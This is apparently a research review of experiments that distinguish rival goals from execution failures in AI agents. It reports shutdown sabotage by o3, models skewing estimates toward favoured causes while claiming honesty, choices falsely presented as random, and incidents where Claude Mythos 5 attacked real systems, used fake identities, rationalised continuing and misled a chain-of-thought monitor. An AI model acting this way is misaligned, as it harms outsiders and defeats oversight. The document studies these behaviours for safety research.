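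Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move immediately. On average, its preferred move changed six times before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. At each point, the researchers also asked six questions about whether there were walls around the agent, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred move went from optimal to suboptimal 161 times, and in 66 of these cases the model answered all six questions correctly throughout. So its choice can get worse while its knowledge of its immediate surroundings stays accurate. However, the questions didn't cover the route to the goal, so the model could have made a mistake there.

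### Changing the text and changing the activations

To find out what controls the choice, Okcu and colleagues first combined the maze from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had led to a different move. On average, the model assigned a probability of 0.60–0.67 to the move from the inserted reasoning and 0.13–0.17 to the move it had originally made in that maze. Telling the model to ignore the mismatched reasoning rarely changed its choice.

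The researchers could often change the model's move by inserting a single sentence claiming that its second choice was correct. The model always switched to the suggested move when it had given less than 70% probability to the move it would otherwise have made, and it switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time.

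The prompt in these experiments still contained the whole maze, so the model had the information to reject the inserted claim, but its choice followed the claim anyway. This suggests that a model may fail to act on what it knows because it follows a bad move recommended in its written reasoning without checking the maze again. But people also often accept a confident correction, and the experiment doesn't show that the model recognized the suggested move as worse.

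Changing the activations had much less effect. The researchers chose the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a nonlinear probe could predict how decided the model was. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning. When the researchers added a direction associated with a particular move to the activations at these tokens, the model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size. Replacing all the activations at these tokens with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases at the most effective layer.

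These results don't establish that the model represents its choice at these tokens without using that representation. The probe measured how decided the model was, not which move it preferred. The model could store these differently, so a steering direction for a particular move could fail even if the model used the information that the probe read. The edits also left the earlier reasoning in place, and later layers could take the original choice from there. Inserting a sentence is a much stronger intervention because every layer processes the sentence, which names the new move outright. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no steering direction known to work on this model, so they could not check whether their steering method could change its moves at all.

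## Telling a different motive from a failure of execution

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to build two towers of roughly equal height from five blocks. The model wasn't given the blocks' heights, but it could measure each block any number of times, with some random error in each reading. It measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements. Then it wrote, "However, for now, I'll proceed", and built a poor pair of towers.

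Training may have given the model a competing goal, such as finishing quickly, which would be motivational divergence. Or the model's conclusion may not have affected what it did next, which would be a knowing-doing gap. The two explanations predict different results when an experimenter repeats the run or changes the task.

### Whether the errors lean one way

If the model's goal is to finish quickly, it should take too few measurements nearly every time. If its execution is faulty, its errors should vary, sometimes measuring too little, sometimes measuring the wrong block and sometimes stacking a block it had planned to leave. In the Boltzmann choice rule, a different goal changes the reward, while unreliable execution lowers $\beta$.

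*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses agents' choices in games to estimate both their preferences and their errors in decision-making. In a new game, these estimates generally predicted choices at least as well as assuming that agents follow their assigned preferences almost perfectly. Asking agents about their preferences was less reliable than estimating them from choices. Agents without an assigned persona seemed more concerned for others when asked than when playing.

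To measure how much errors scatter, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a model the same task about 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its individual answers differ from that average. An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and 1 means its errors cancel out on average.

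One of their benchmarks was SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix real software bugs. If an agent's code passes a given unit test in a share $p$ of runs, the split for that test is

$$1-p=(1-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

An agent that always passes the same half of the tests and always fails the rest has an incoherence of 0. An agent that passes each test half the time has the same total error but an incoherence of 0.5.

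The measure also has a weakness. For a single unit test, dividing the variance $p(1-p)$ by the error $1-p$ gives $p$, the pass rate. An agent that fails a test at random in 90% of runs therefore has an incoherence of only 0.1 and looks systematic. An agent can score low because it rarely succeeds, even if it isn't pursuing something else.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025. On knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about safety, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Differences in question difficulty could explain this, so they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent but about equally accurate.

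*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the scatter in errors after long reasoning may come from the questions, because a long plausible argument can support more of the answer choices than a short one can. That explanation doesn't imply that long reasoning weakens a model's pursuit of its goal.

The relationship with model size was less consistent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made less scattered errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as scattered as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. This suggests that if a majority vote over many runs corrects a particular failure, a consistent rival goal is unlikely to have caused it.

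### Learning the target before learning to reach it

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Each model took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, relying on its own predictions. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the correct objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over long sequences of actions.

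But the models always took their most likely step, so the variance comes from the different starting points and not from repeated runs. Suppose a model always stops one centimeter short of the target. If the starting points surround the target, the endpoints average to the target exactly. The bias is then zero and all of the error counts as variance, even though the model makes the same mistake every time.

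In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the small models were biased because they lacked ability, not because they were inclined toward a wrong goal. He adds that a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly "coherent" by the paper's definition. One of the researchers replied that the term had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and conceded that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment.

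A biased habit is also systematic, but it isn't a goal. One example is the 2B Gemma model's tendency to repeat the most frequent button in its history. The moves toward a useless key that Arghal and colleagues observed may be another. Repeating the run can't distinguish such a habit from a goal, so an experimenter also has to change what the action achieves.

Even a bias that reflects a goal can come from different sources. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from the training objective, as with the CoinRun agent, and the training objective's departure from what the designers intended, as with the coding model's flawed tests. They believe the objectives in their own tasks had no meaningful flaws, so their results provide little evidence about how often flawed training produces consistent pursuit of the wrong goal.

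A rival goal can also produce scattered errors. An agent that wants to avoid work might skip a test in one run, invent a result in another and declare the task impossible in a third. These errors differ, but all of them save effort. Evaluators should therefore score the errors by how well they serve the suspected goal, and compare the scores with those that random errors would get.

### Skill that goes unused

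A bad tower might just show that a model can't measure blocks well. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its skills. For the simpler task of building the tallest possible tower from two blocks, the procedure is:

1. Ask the model to estimate the height of one block, with no other task, and record its errors over many runs.
2. Take the true heights from the tower-building runs and add errors drawn at random from those records.
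3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest and record the true height of their tower. The average over 10,000 simulations is the performance that the model's skill allows.
4. Compute the average height of a tower made from two random blocks.

If $R$ is the average height of the model's actual towers, its goal-directedness is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{skill}}-R_{\text{random}}}.$$

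For example, suppose that the blocks are 9, 8 and 6 cm tall. The possible towers are 17, 15 and 14 cm, so random choice gives 15.33 cm on average. If the model's measuring skill would let it build the 17 cm tower 90% of the time and the 15 cm tower otherwise, $R_{\text{skill}}$ is 16.8. If its actual towers average 16.1 cm, then

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{16.1-15.33}{16.8-15.33}=0.52.$$

The model has used about half of the advantage its skill offers. A model that is worse at measuring, with an $R_{\text{skill}}$ of 16.1, would score 1 for building the same towers.

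Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, all much weaker than current ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their skills fully, but most models fell short on some tasks, especially those that required measuring. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but when they also had to plan the towers, they did no better than the other models.

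The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks and on a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Longer conversations didn't fully explain the shortfall. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation than when the models had to organize the whole task themselves.

A low score is good evidence that a model has a skill it isn't using, if the model understands how the subtasks fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that models nearly always did, though some needed a hint that their first idea for arranging the blocks might not be the best. But the score doesn't show why the skill goes unused. They point out that developers may have trained models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measurement.

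*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) offers some independent evidence of such background preferences. In it, 20 models chose between tasks and then performed the ones they chose. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative. A model that prefers to avoid tedious work may also put less effort into the subtask meant to measure its full skill, which would make its goal-directedness score too high.

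In the block task, an optional command that takes ten readings at once could distinguish effort-saving from a knowing-doing gap. A model that stops early to save effort should start using the command. If the model concludes that it needs more readings but this conclusion doesn't affect its choice of action, making readings easier to take should help much less.

### Clearer instructions

An agent may seem to have a rival goal when it is actually following one of two conflicting instructions. Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, reported an apparent case in 2025. While models were working through math problems, a message warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models, especially o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, which looked like a drive for self-preservation.

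Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. They counted the model as compliant only if it asked for the next problem immediately.

| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
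| The same, plus a statement that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

In the second version, whenever the model failed to comply, its reasoning mentioned completing its task or saving its progress. In 89% of these cases, its reasoning also included doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs. Ambiguity therefore explains much of the apparent resistance, and the model was mostly trying to finish the work the user had given it.

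The result doesn't rule out a weak preference for survival, because a clear instruction can override a motive without removing it. Palisade's own clarifications reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. The shutdown after the task is stronger evidence, since it removes the user's reason for continuing but would leave a survival motive in place. The threat of being wiped would have been more informative with the instructions that produced 84% compliance, because a survival motive too weak to overcome an explicit priority could still have lowered that rate.

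The clarified version also changed two things at once. The researchers had noticed that the model sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown, so they told it to keep requesting the next problem. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from fixing a mistake about which action to take rather than from settling a conflict between goals.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a related test for agents that cause harm during long tasks. The experimenter repeats the relevant information just before the decision and, in a separate version, gives the agent a way to ask for more. If repeating the information fixes the behavior, the agent is taken to have lost track of that information. If the agent asks and then avoids the harm, it is taken to have failed to look for information it needed. The post attributes the remaining failures to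 the agent's values. Nobody has reported running this test, and its results would not justify such firm conclusions. A reminder can also make a rule seem more important, which could change the behavior of an agent with a rival goal. The remaining failures could include bad planning by an agent with the right values.

### Higher stakes

If an agent holds back because it doesn't care enough about the task, attaching something it values to success should improve its work. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this on seven models. Each model first chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or funding different policies. The choices were consistent enough for a fitted ranking to predict 94% of held-out choices.

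Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. According to the prompt, if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the prompts.

| Comparison | How often the former won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
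| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when asked to, so the tasks and judges were sensitive enough to detect a difference, but the models didn't write better to bring about outcomes they preferred. If changing the stakes has no effect, the agent's execution isn't necessarily at fault. The agent may have a rival goal that the stakes don't affect, or preferences that affect its choices but not its effort. The models still wrote worse for harmful causes after the researchers filtered out refusals, though this could reflect partial refusal.

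*Artificial Effort* (2026) also found that offering payment had no consistent effect on accuracy, and argues that language models have no effort to adjust because each query triggers a fixed computation. This argument can't be right for models that decide how long to reason or how often to use a tool. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), threatening a loss of money consistently made models write more, but encouragement had mixed effects on the quality of their work.

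Everitt and colleagues moderately improved Gemini 2.0 Flash's performance by telling it to "really go for it", but the model still fell well short of what its skills allowed. Even when encouragement works, it is a poor way to tell a different motive from a failure of execution, because it might strengthen the assigned goal against a rival goal or just make the model spend more time checking its work.

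### The same skill for a different beneficiary

A better test keeps the task the same and changes who benefits from the result. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate estimate but mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. The other version swapped the two causes.

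Most models shifted their estimates toward whichever side of the bet helped the good cause. A habit of overestimating can't explain this, because the shift changed direction when the bet was reversed. In one run, the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million. A summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning shows estimates of 54, 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, with repeated assurances that it was being honest. The model understood the request for accuracy but adjusted its assumptions until the result served another goal, which fits motivational divergence. But it may not have represented its final estimate as biased, so it is less clear that it knew the better answer.

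In a similar experiment, Betley and colleagues told models to send money to a named recipient with a tool that always returned an error, and counted the attempts. All the models tried more often for some recipients than for others. Every transfer required the same skill and failed the same way, so general clumsiness with tools can't explain the difference. But some of the repetition may come from a model being stuck in a loop rather than from deliberate effort. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could choose the recipient, it never gave up in 68% of runs and had made about 149 attempts by the time the experiment cut it off.

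Changing the beneficiary can also change what a model believes. Coding agents gave higher scores to answers labeled as coming from more capable models, even though the same model had written all of them. This could be favoritism, but the agents could also reasonably expect better work from a more capable model. Claude Code scored answers attributed to Claude Opus 3 above those attributed to GPT-4o, while OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to rate fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

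Another of their experiments tests execution directly. Users asked a model to pick randomly between two leisure activities. A model might favor one activity because it prefers that activity, or because language models are bad at choosing randomly. In some versions, the researchers therefore gave the models a clock or a coin-flip tool. The table shows how strongly the models' picks correlated with their stated preferences.

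| Model | No tool | Clock | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |

The coin removed the bias, so none of these models had a strong enough preference for one activity to override the flip. But inability to choose randomly doesn't fully explain the bias, because three of the four models stayed biased with the clock, even though they could have chosen fairly by picking the first option whenever the last digit was even. Unlike the coin, the clock lets the model decide what each reading means after seeing the time. In many cases, the model chose an activity deliberately in its reasoning, then presented the choice as random in its reply.

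### Verdicts and mixed cases

| Test | Points to a rival goal | Points to failed execution | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the run | Errors keep serving the same outcome | Errors scatter and a majority vote corrects them | Habits are systematic too, and one goal can produce varied errors |
| Measure the skills separately | No verdict alone, but a shortfall makes inability less likely | No verdict alone, for the same reason | The model may hold back in the subtasks or not know how to combine them |
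| Clarify the instructions | The behavior continues although the model understands them | The behavior stops once the model knows which action to take | Instructions can override a weak rival goal, or settle a conflict between two assigned tasks |
| Raise the stakes | Behavior follows stakes that matter only to the suspected goal | Errors stay the same although the model responds to other incentives | Preferences may not affect effort, and encouragement can improve execution |
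| Change the beneficiary | Performance improves or errors reverse when the suspected goal benefits | Equally poor performance for every beneficiary | The change may affect beliefs, and the model may not care about either beneficiary |
| Supply a tool that does the difficult step | The model avoids the tool or uses it selectively | The failure disappears | The tool may also remove the freedom that a rival goal was exploiting |

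Gemini 1.5 Pro's hasty tower could come from a different motive or from a failure of execution. Every model measured less in larger tasks, so the errors are biased in one direction, and Gemini could measure more carefully when that was its only task. A goal of finishing quickly would explain both facts, but so would a habit of moving on after one reading. One could test this by telling the model that an uneven pair of towers means starting over with more blocks. Careful measurement would then be the quickest way to finish, so a model with that goal should measure more, while a habit should persist. The warning also implies that accuracy matters, which could itself make a model measure more, so the test needs a control that stresses accuracy without mentioning extra work.

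A failure may also need two causes at once. A mild preference for finishing might affect the model's actions only when the model's own conclusion has little influence on its next step. Either weakening the preference or strengthening the conclusion's influence would then fix the failure, so an experimenter who tried only one fix would wrongly attribute the failure to a single cause.

Testing the fixes for the preference and the weak link separately and together helps show how each contributes to the failures. Suppose the model stops too early in 60% of runs with neither fix and in 5% with both. If each fix alone also lowers the rate to about 5%, most of the failures need both causes. If each fix alone lowers it only to about 30%, some runs probably fail because of the preference and others because of the weak link, so neither cause explains all the failures.

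## Agents that recognize possible harm and continue

A configuration error in a cybersecurity exercise gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 access to the real internet, and the model took harmful actions against unrelated systems. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which deliberately allowed internet access, the model tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

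Both exercises asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The intended objective also included leaving everyone outside the exercise alone. Mythos 5 violated that part of the objective in pursuit of the data, while repeatedly calling the internet a simulation in its chain of thought. If it believed this for good reasons, it lacked information and its motives may have been fine. If it recognized that it might be harming real people, the cause could be motivational divergence or a knowing-doing gap.

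Anthropic's first explanation, given on July 30, was that the model appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated this account. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published a few days later, was more cautious about the institute's own test, stating that AISI could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

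In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the first claim because it had rested only on the model's stated beliefs. The model's written reasoning also misled an automated monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions with access to the chain of thought, but about 50% without it.

### Whether the model could recognize the evidence

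Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the preceding context. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be from real systems. In its chain of thought during the original run, Mythos 5 clearly judged the outputs to be from real systems for only 1% of actions, treated them as part of the simulation for 72%, and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

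The contrast between 79% and 1% overstates the bias. The researchers asked the separate instances for a judgment, but the model in the original run had no reason to comment on every output. That model also had information the separate instances lacked. Its instructions said it had no internet access, and part of its environment really was simulated.

Bayes' rule shows how much difference this information should make. After outputs $e_1,\dots,e_n$, the odds are

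$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(\text{simulated}\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})}\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{P(e_i\mid\text{real})}{P(e_i\mid\text{simulated})}.$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose the model initially puts the odds at 1,000 to 1 that it is in a simulation. Each output that looks real doubles the odds that the system is real, and every other output halves them. If 79% of outputs look real, the two explanations become equally likely after about 17 outputs, early in this run of more than 1,800 actions.

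The formula treats the outputs as independent evidence. But a complete replica of the internet would also produce realistic outputs, so each new output gives little information to a model that takes this possibility seriously. The model's judgment should then depend on how likely it is that anyone built such a replica for one exercise. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real.

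The answers to follow-up questions are better evidence of bias. Anthropic cut off the transcript (the record of the run) at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the harmful plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero while the model carried out the plan.

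The model acknowledged the risk most often around the time it chose the plan, and less often as evidence accumulated that the internet was real. At about the same point in the original run, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the planned step would not be okay on the real internet, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

The model's stated belief also depended partly on how the context described the situation, even when the description had no bearing on whether the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Late in the run, the share jumped from near zero to about 40% after a compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long run with a summary.

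When the model admitted some possibility of harm, usually as a hedge such as "10% chance", the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When challenged, it called this a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

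The challenge only pointed out that continuing conflicted with the model's admission, and added no new evidence about the internet. This is one of the clearest signs of biased reasoning in the case, and it also counts against a simple knowing-doing gap. If the model's recognition of the risk had merely failed to influence its choice of action, bringing up the risk just before the choice should often have made it stop.

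### Editing the transcript

Resampling depends less on the model answering honestly than follow-up questions do. Researchers edit the transcript at a chosen point, let the model continue from there many times, and measure how often it still takes the action. Another Claude model simulates the responses the tested model gets, so the replays affect nobody.

Anthropic did this at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the harmful plan. When it added cues that the system was real, the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which the model took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

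If the model acted only because it believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have reduced the harmful actions. But the cues may have changed how the model described the target more than what it expected to happen. When the researchers asked after the replays whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the model acknowledged this in 17% of cases with the realism cues and 10% without them. These figures combine two decision points, and their margins of error overlap. The model therefore described the target as possibly real much more often than it acknowledged that it might do harm.

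The researchers then added a line stating that the target was live on the public internet and not a replica. In these replays, Mythos 5 never continued by the original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

A simple model of the choice can explain both results. Let $b$ be the value that the agent places on solving the exercise, $p$ its probability of causing real harm, and $h$ the weight it gives to that harm. It continues if

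$$b>ph,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p<\frac{b}{h}.$$

If $b/h$ is 0.5, the agent continues whether $p$ is 5% or 30%, but stops if harm is certain. Such an agent cares about real people, but far too little. If Mythos 5 sincerely put the probability of harm at 5% and continued, it gave the harm less than 20 times the weight it gave to solving the exercise. Anthropic calls this willingness to risk harm for a narrow task recklessness.

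Two other Claude models in similar incidents responded to different edits. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but usually claimed to have permission. Adding evidence that the company was real hardly changed how often the model engaged with it (69% of replays without the evidence and 67% with it). A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was harmless reading. A message from the operator prohibiting access lowered the rate to zero. A mistaken belief about permission therefore explains much of Opus 4.7's behavior, although the model hardly ever checked whether it had permission.

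The second was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. In the original run, it stopped after recognizing a real company's name, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. It always stopped when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never stopped when they began it with a statement that the situation was simulated. This shows that the inserted statement controls whether the model stops. It is weaker evidence about what the model believed, because the model may just have followed the statement, as gpt-oss-20b did in the maze.

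The researchers also gave this model permission to end the task without penalty if its environment had failed. It then quit within four turns in every replay that began when its original target went offline, so permission to stop could override its drive to finish. Giving Mythos 5 the same permission would be a useful test, because a model that continues only for lack of an acceptable way to stop should then quit.

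### Reminders that lose their effect

Some of the behavior may come from momentum, meaning the model continues a course of action because it has already started. To test this, Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the model must not interact with any others.

| Turns between the reminder and the choice | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
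|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model still had access to the instruction three turns later, because it was still in the context, but the instruction affected its actions less and less. This looks like a knowing-doing gap. The same pattern could appear if the model had a rival goal that a fresh instruction from the user temporarily outweighed.

The intervening turns apparently came from the original run, in which nobody had given the reminder. When the reminder comes three turns early, the transcript therefore shows an agent that has already ignored it three times, and the model may be continuing in that role. Such histories would be rare in practice. If the four stopping rates applied one after another in a live run, the chance of continuing past all four choices would be only

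$$0.10\times0.45\times0.55\times0.60\approx1.5\%.$$

The result shows that the model's own recent actions can weaken an instruction's effect, and Anthropic saw the same pattern in the incidents with Opus 4.7 and the internal research model. It doesn't mean that 60% of real runs would continue three turns after a reminder.

### Doubts in the activations

Anthropic also looked for signs of doubts that the model didn't write down, again using natural language autoencoders to translate activations into short descriptions. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in its chain of thought for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the descriptions suggested that something was real, although the surrounding text didn't.

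A second tool measured how closely the activations resembled those that usually precede a given word. Where the model called the environment simulated, the tool detected activations linked to words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

Both results are weak evidence of hidden doubt. The translation tool can produce false descriptions, and the word "real" in them could mean that a service works, not that it exists outside the exercise. Applying the tool to runs in a simulated environment would show how often it wrongly gives such descriptions.

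The tool also described some of the model's answers to follow-up questions as rationalizations, for example as "building a justification for continuing". It did so consistently for 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Anthropic acknowledges that the tool may only have summarized the text, since the model was writing a justification in these answers.

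The researchers found no reliable signal of this kind in answers where the internal research model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This comparison is inconclusive because those answers contained no argument for continuing that the tool could have summarized. A better comparison would use equally long arguments for continuing in cases where continuing was justified.

### Replays of the UK test

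Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of AISI's 43 runs with the model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Deceiving a simulated person could be a legitimate part of such an exercise, so the fake identities don't show that the model knew the maintainer was real.

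AISI examined that question in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the summary of the model's earlier work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and made up to 16 edits to it suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it whether continuing would harm a real person and whether doing so was out of scope.

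With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every replay, including all 25 with the full set of edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that unambiguous evidence stopped the original route, but Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, before the model had committed to the plan. AISI put its edits in a long summary of an attack already under way, which still listed further action against the maintainer as the next steps. The summary therefore contained both a statement that the maintainer was off limits and instructions to proceed. Deleting the plan from the summary would show how much of the behavior came from following those instructions.

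Six of the seven models in AISI's main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The six were Claude Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their behavior was clear in just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

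The models mentioned harm to real people or systems in their chain of thought in only 11–57% of the runs in which they continued the attack, depending on the model. In the other runs, the model may have continued because it never considered the harm, which would be closer to a knowing-doing gap or carelessness than to a deliberate choice to do harm.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers to a direct question, it cited a file in the project with instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of the solution. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

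They see this one-sidedness as evidence of motivated reasoning. But the maintainer was real, so invalid arguments would tend to favor the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, even if the model had no motive. A fairer test would reverse which conclusion helps with the task. For example, the exercise could give credit only for finding a real person's public project. If the model then gave bad arguments that a simulated person was real, the task would be shaping its reasoning.

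The change in the model's answers during an attack is stronger evidence. The researchers questioned Mythos 5 after each turn of the replays with all 16 edits, and as the attack went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated. Claude Opus 5, which judged only the new outputs, found that they were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs and evidence for a link in only one. Mythos 5's stated belief moved in the opposite direction from the evidence, as happened in Anthropic's incident.

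### Newer models

Both organizations also tested a range of models in new simulated exercises. AISI counted runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic counted runs with any severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or deceiving a person.

| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: at least one severely harmful action |
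|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Anthropic's rates are higher partly because it counted more kinds of action and because the AI system running its exercises tried to provoke bad behavior. But in both sets of tests, the models released after Mythos 5 did much better. Claude Opus 5.5, which only AISI tested, never tried to deliver malicious code.

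XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares the two October reports and describes a disagreement about why the newer models behaved well. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized a test.

Anthropic's September report has some evidence for the training explanation. One evaluation scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and the two newer models averaged less than 2. Opus 5's average fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 late in it. Anthropic also found that more alignment training lowered the scores. But these scenarios were simulated too, so models that recognized them as tests of their conduct could also have scored well.

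AISI has evidence for the other explanation. Mythos 5 considered that the exercises might be alignment tests in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models considered this far more often. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, models that suspect such a test generally don't attack.

Recognizing a simulation can also make a model behave worse, because it may see no harm in attacking people it thinks are fake. A model that thinks researchers are judging its conduct, by contrast, has a reason to behave well. In Anthropic's exercises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was fake. They concluded this less often than Mythos 5 did, and were less likely to do severe harm when they did. Recognizing a simulation therefore doesn't explain their improvement, but recognizing a test of alignment still could.

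Mythos 5.2, a later model, shows more awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that signs that this awareness influenced a choice appeared in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this changes the model's behavior. Researchers could test this by steering the newer models against their internal representation of being tested and repeating the exercises. If harmful actions rose toward the level of Mythos 5, while steering in random directions had no such effect, the improvement would be largely due to the models recognizing the test.

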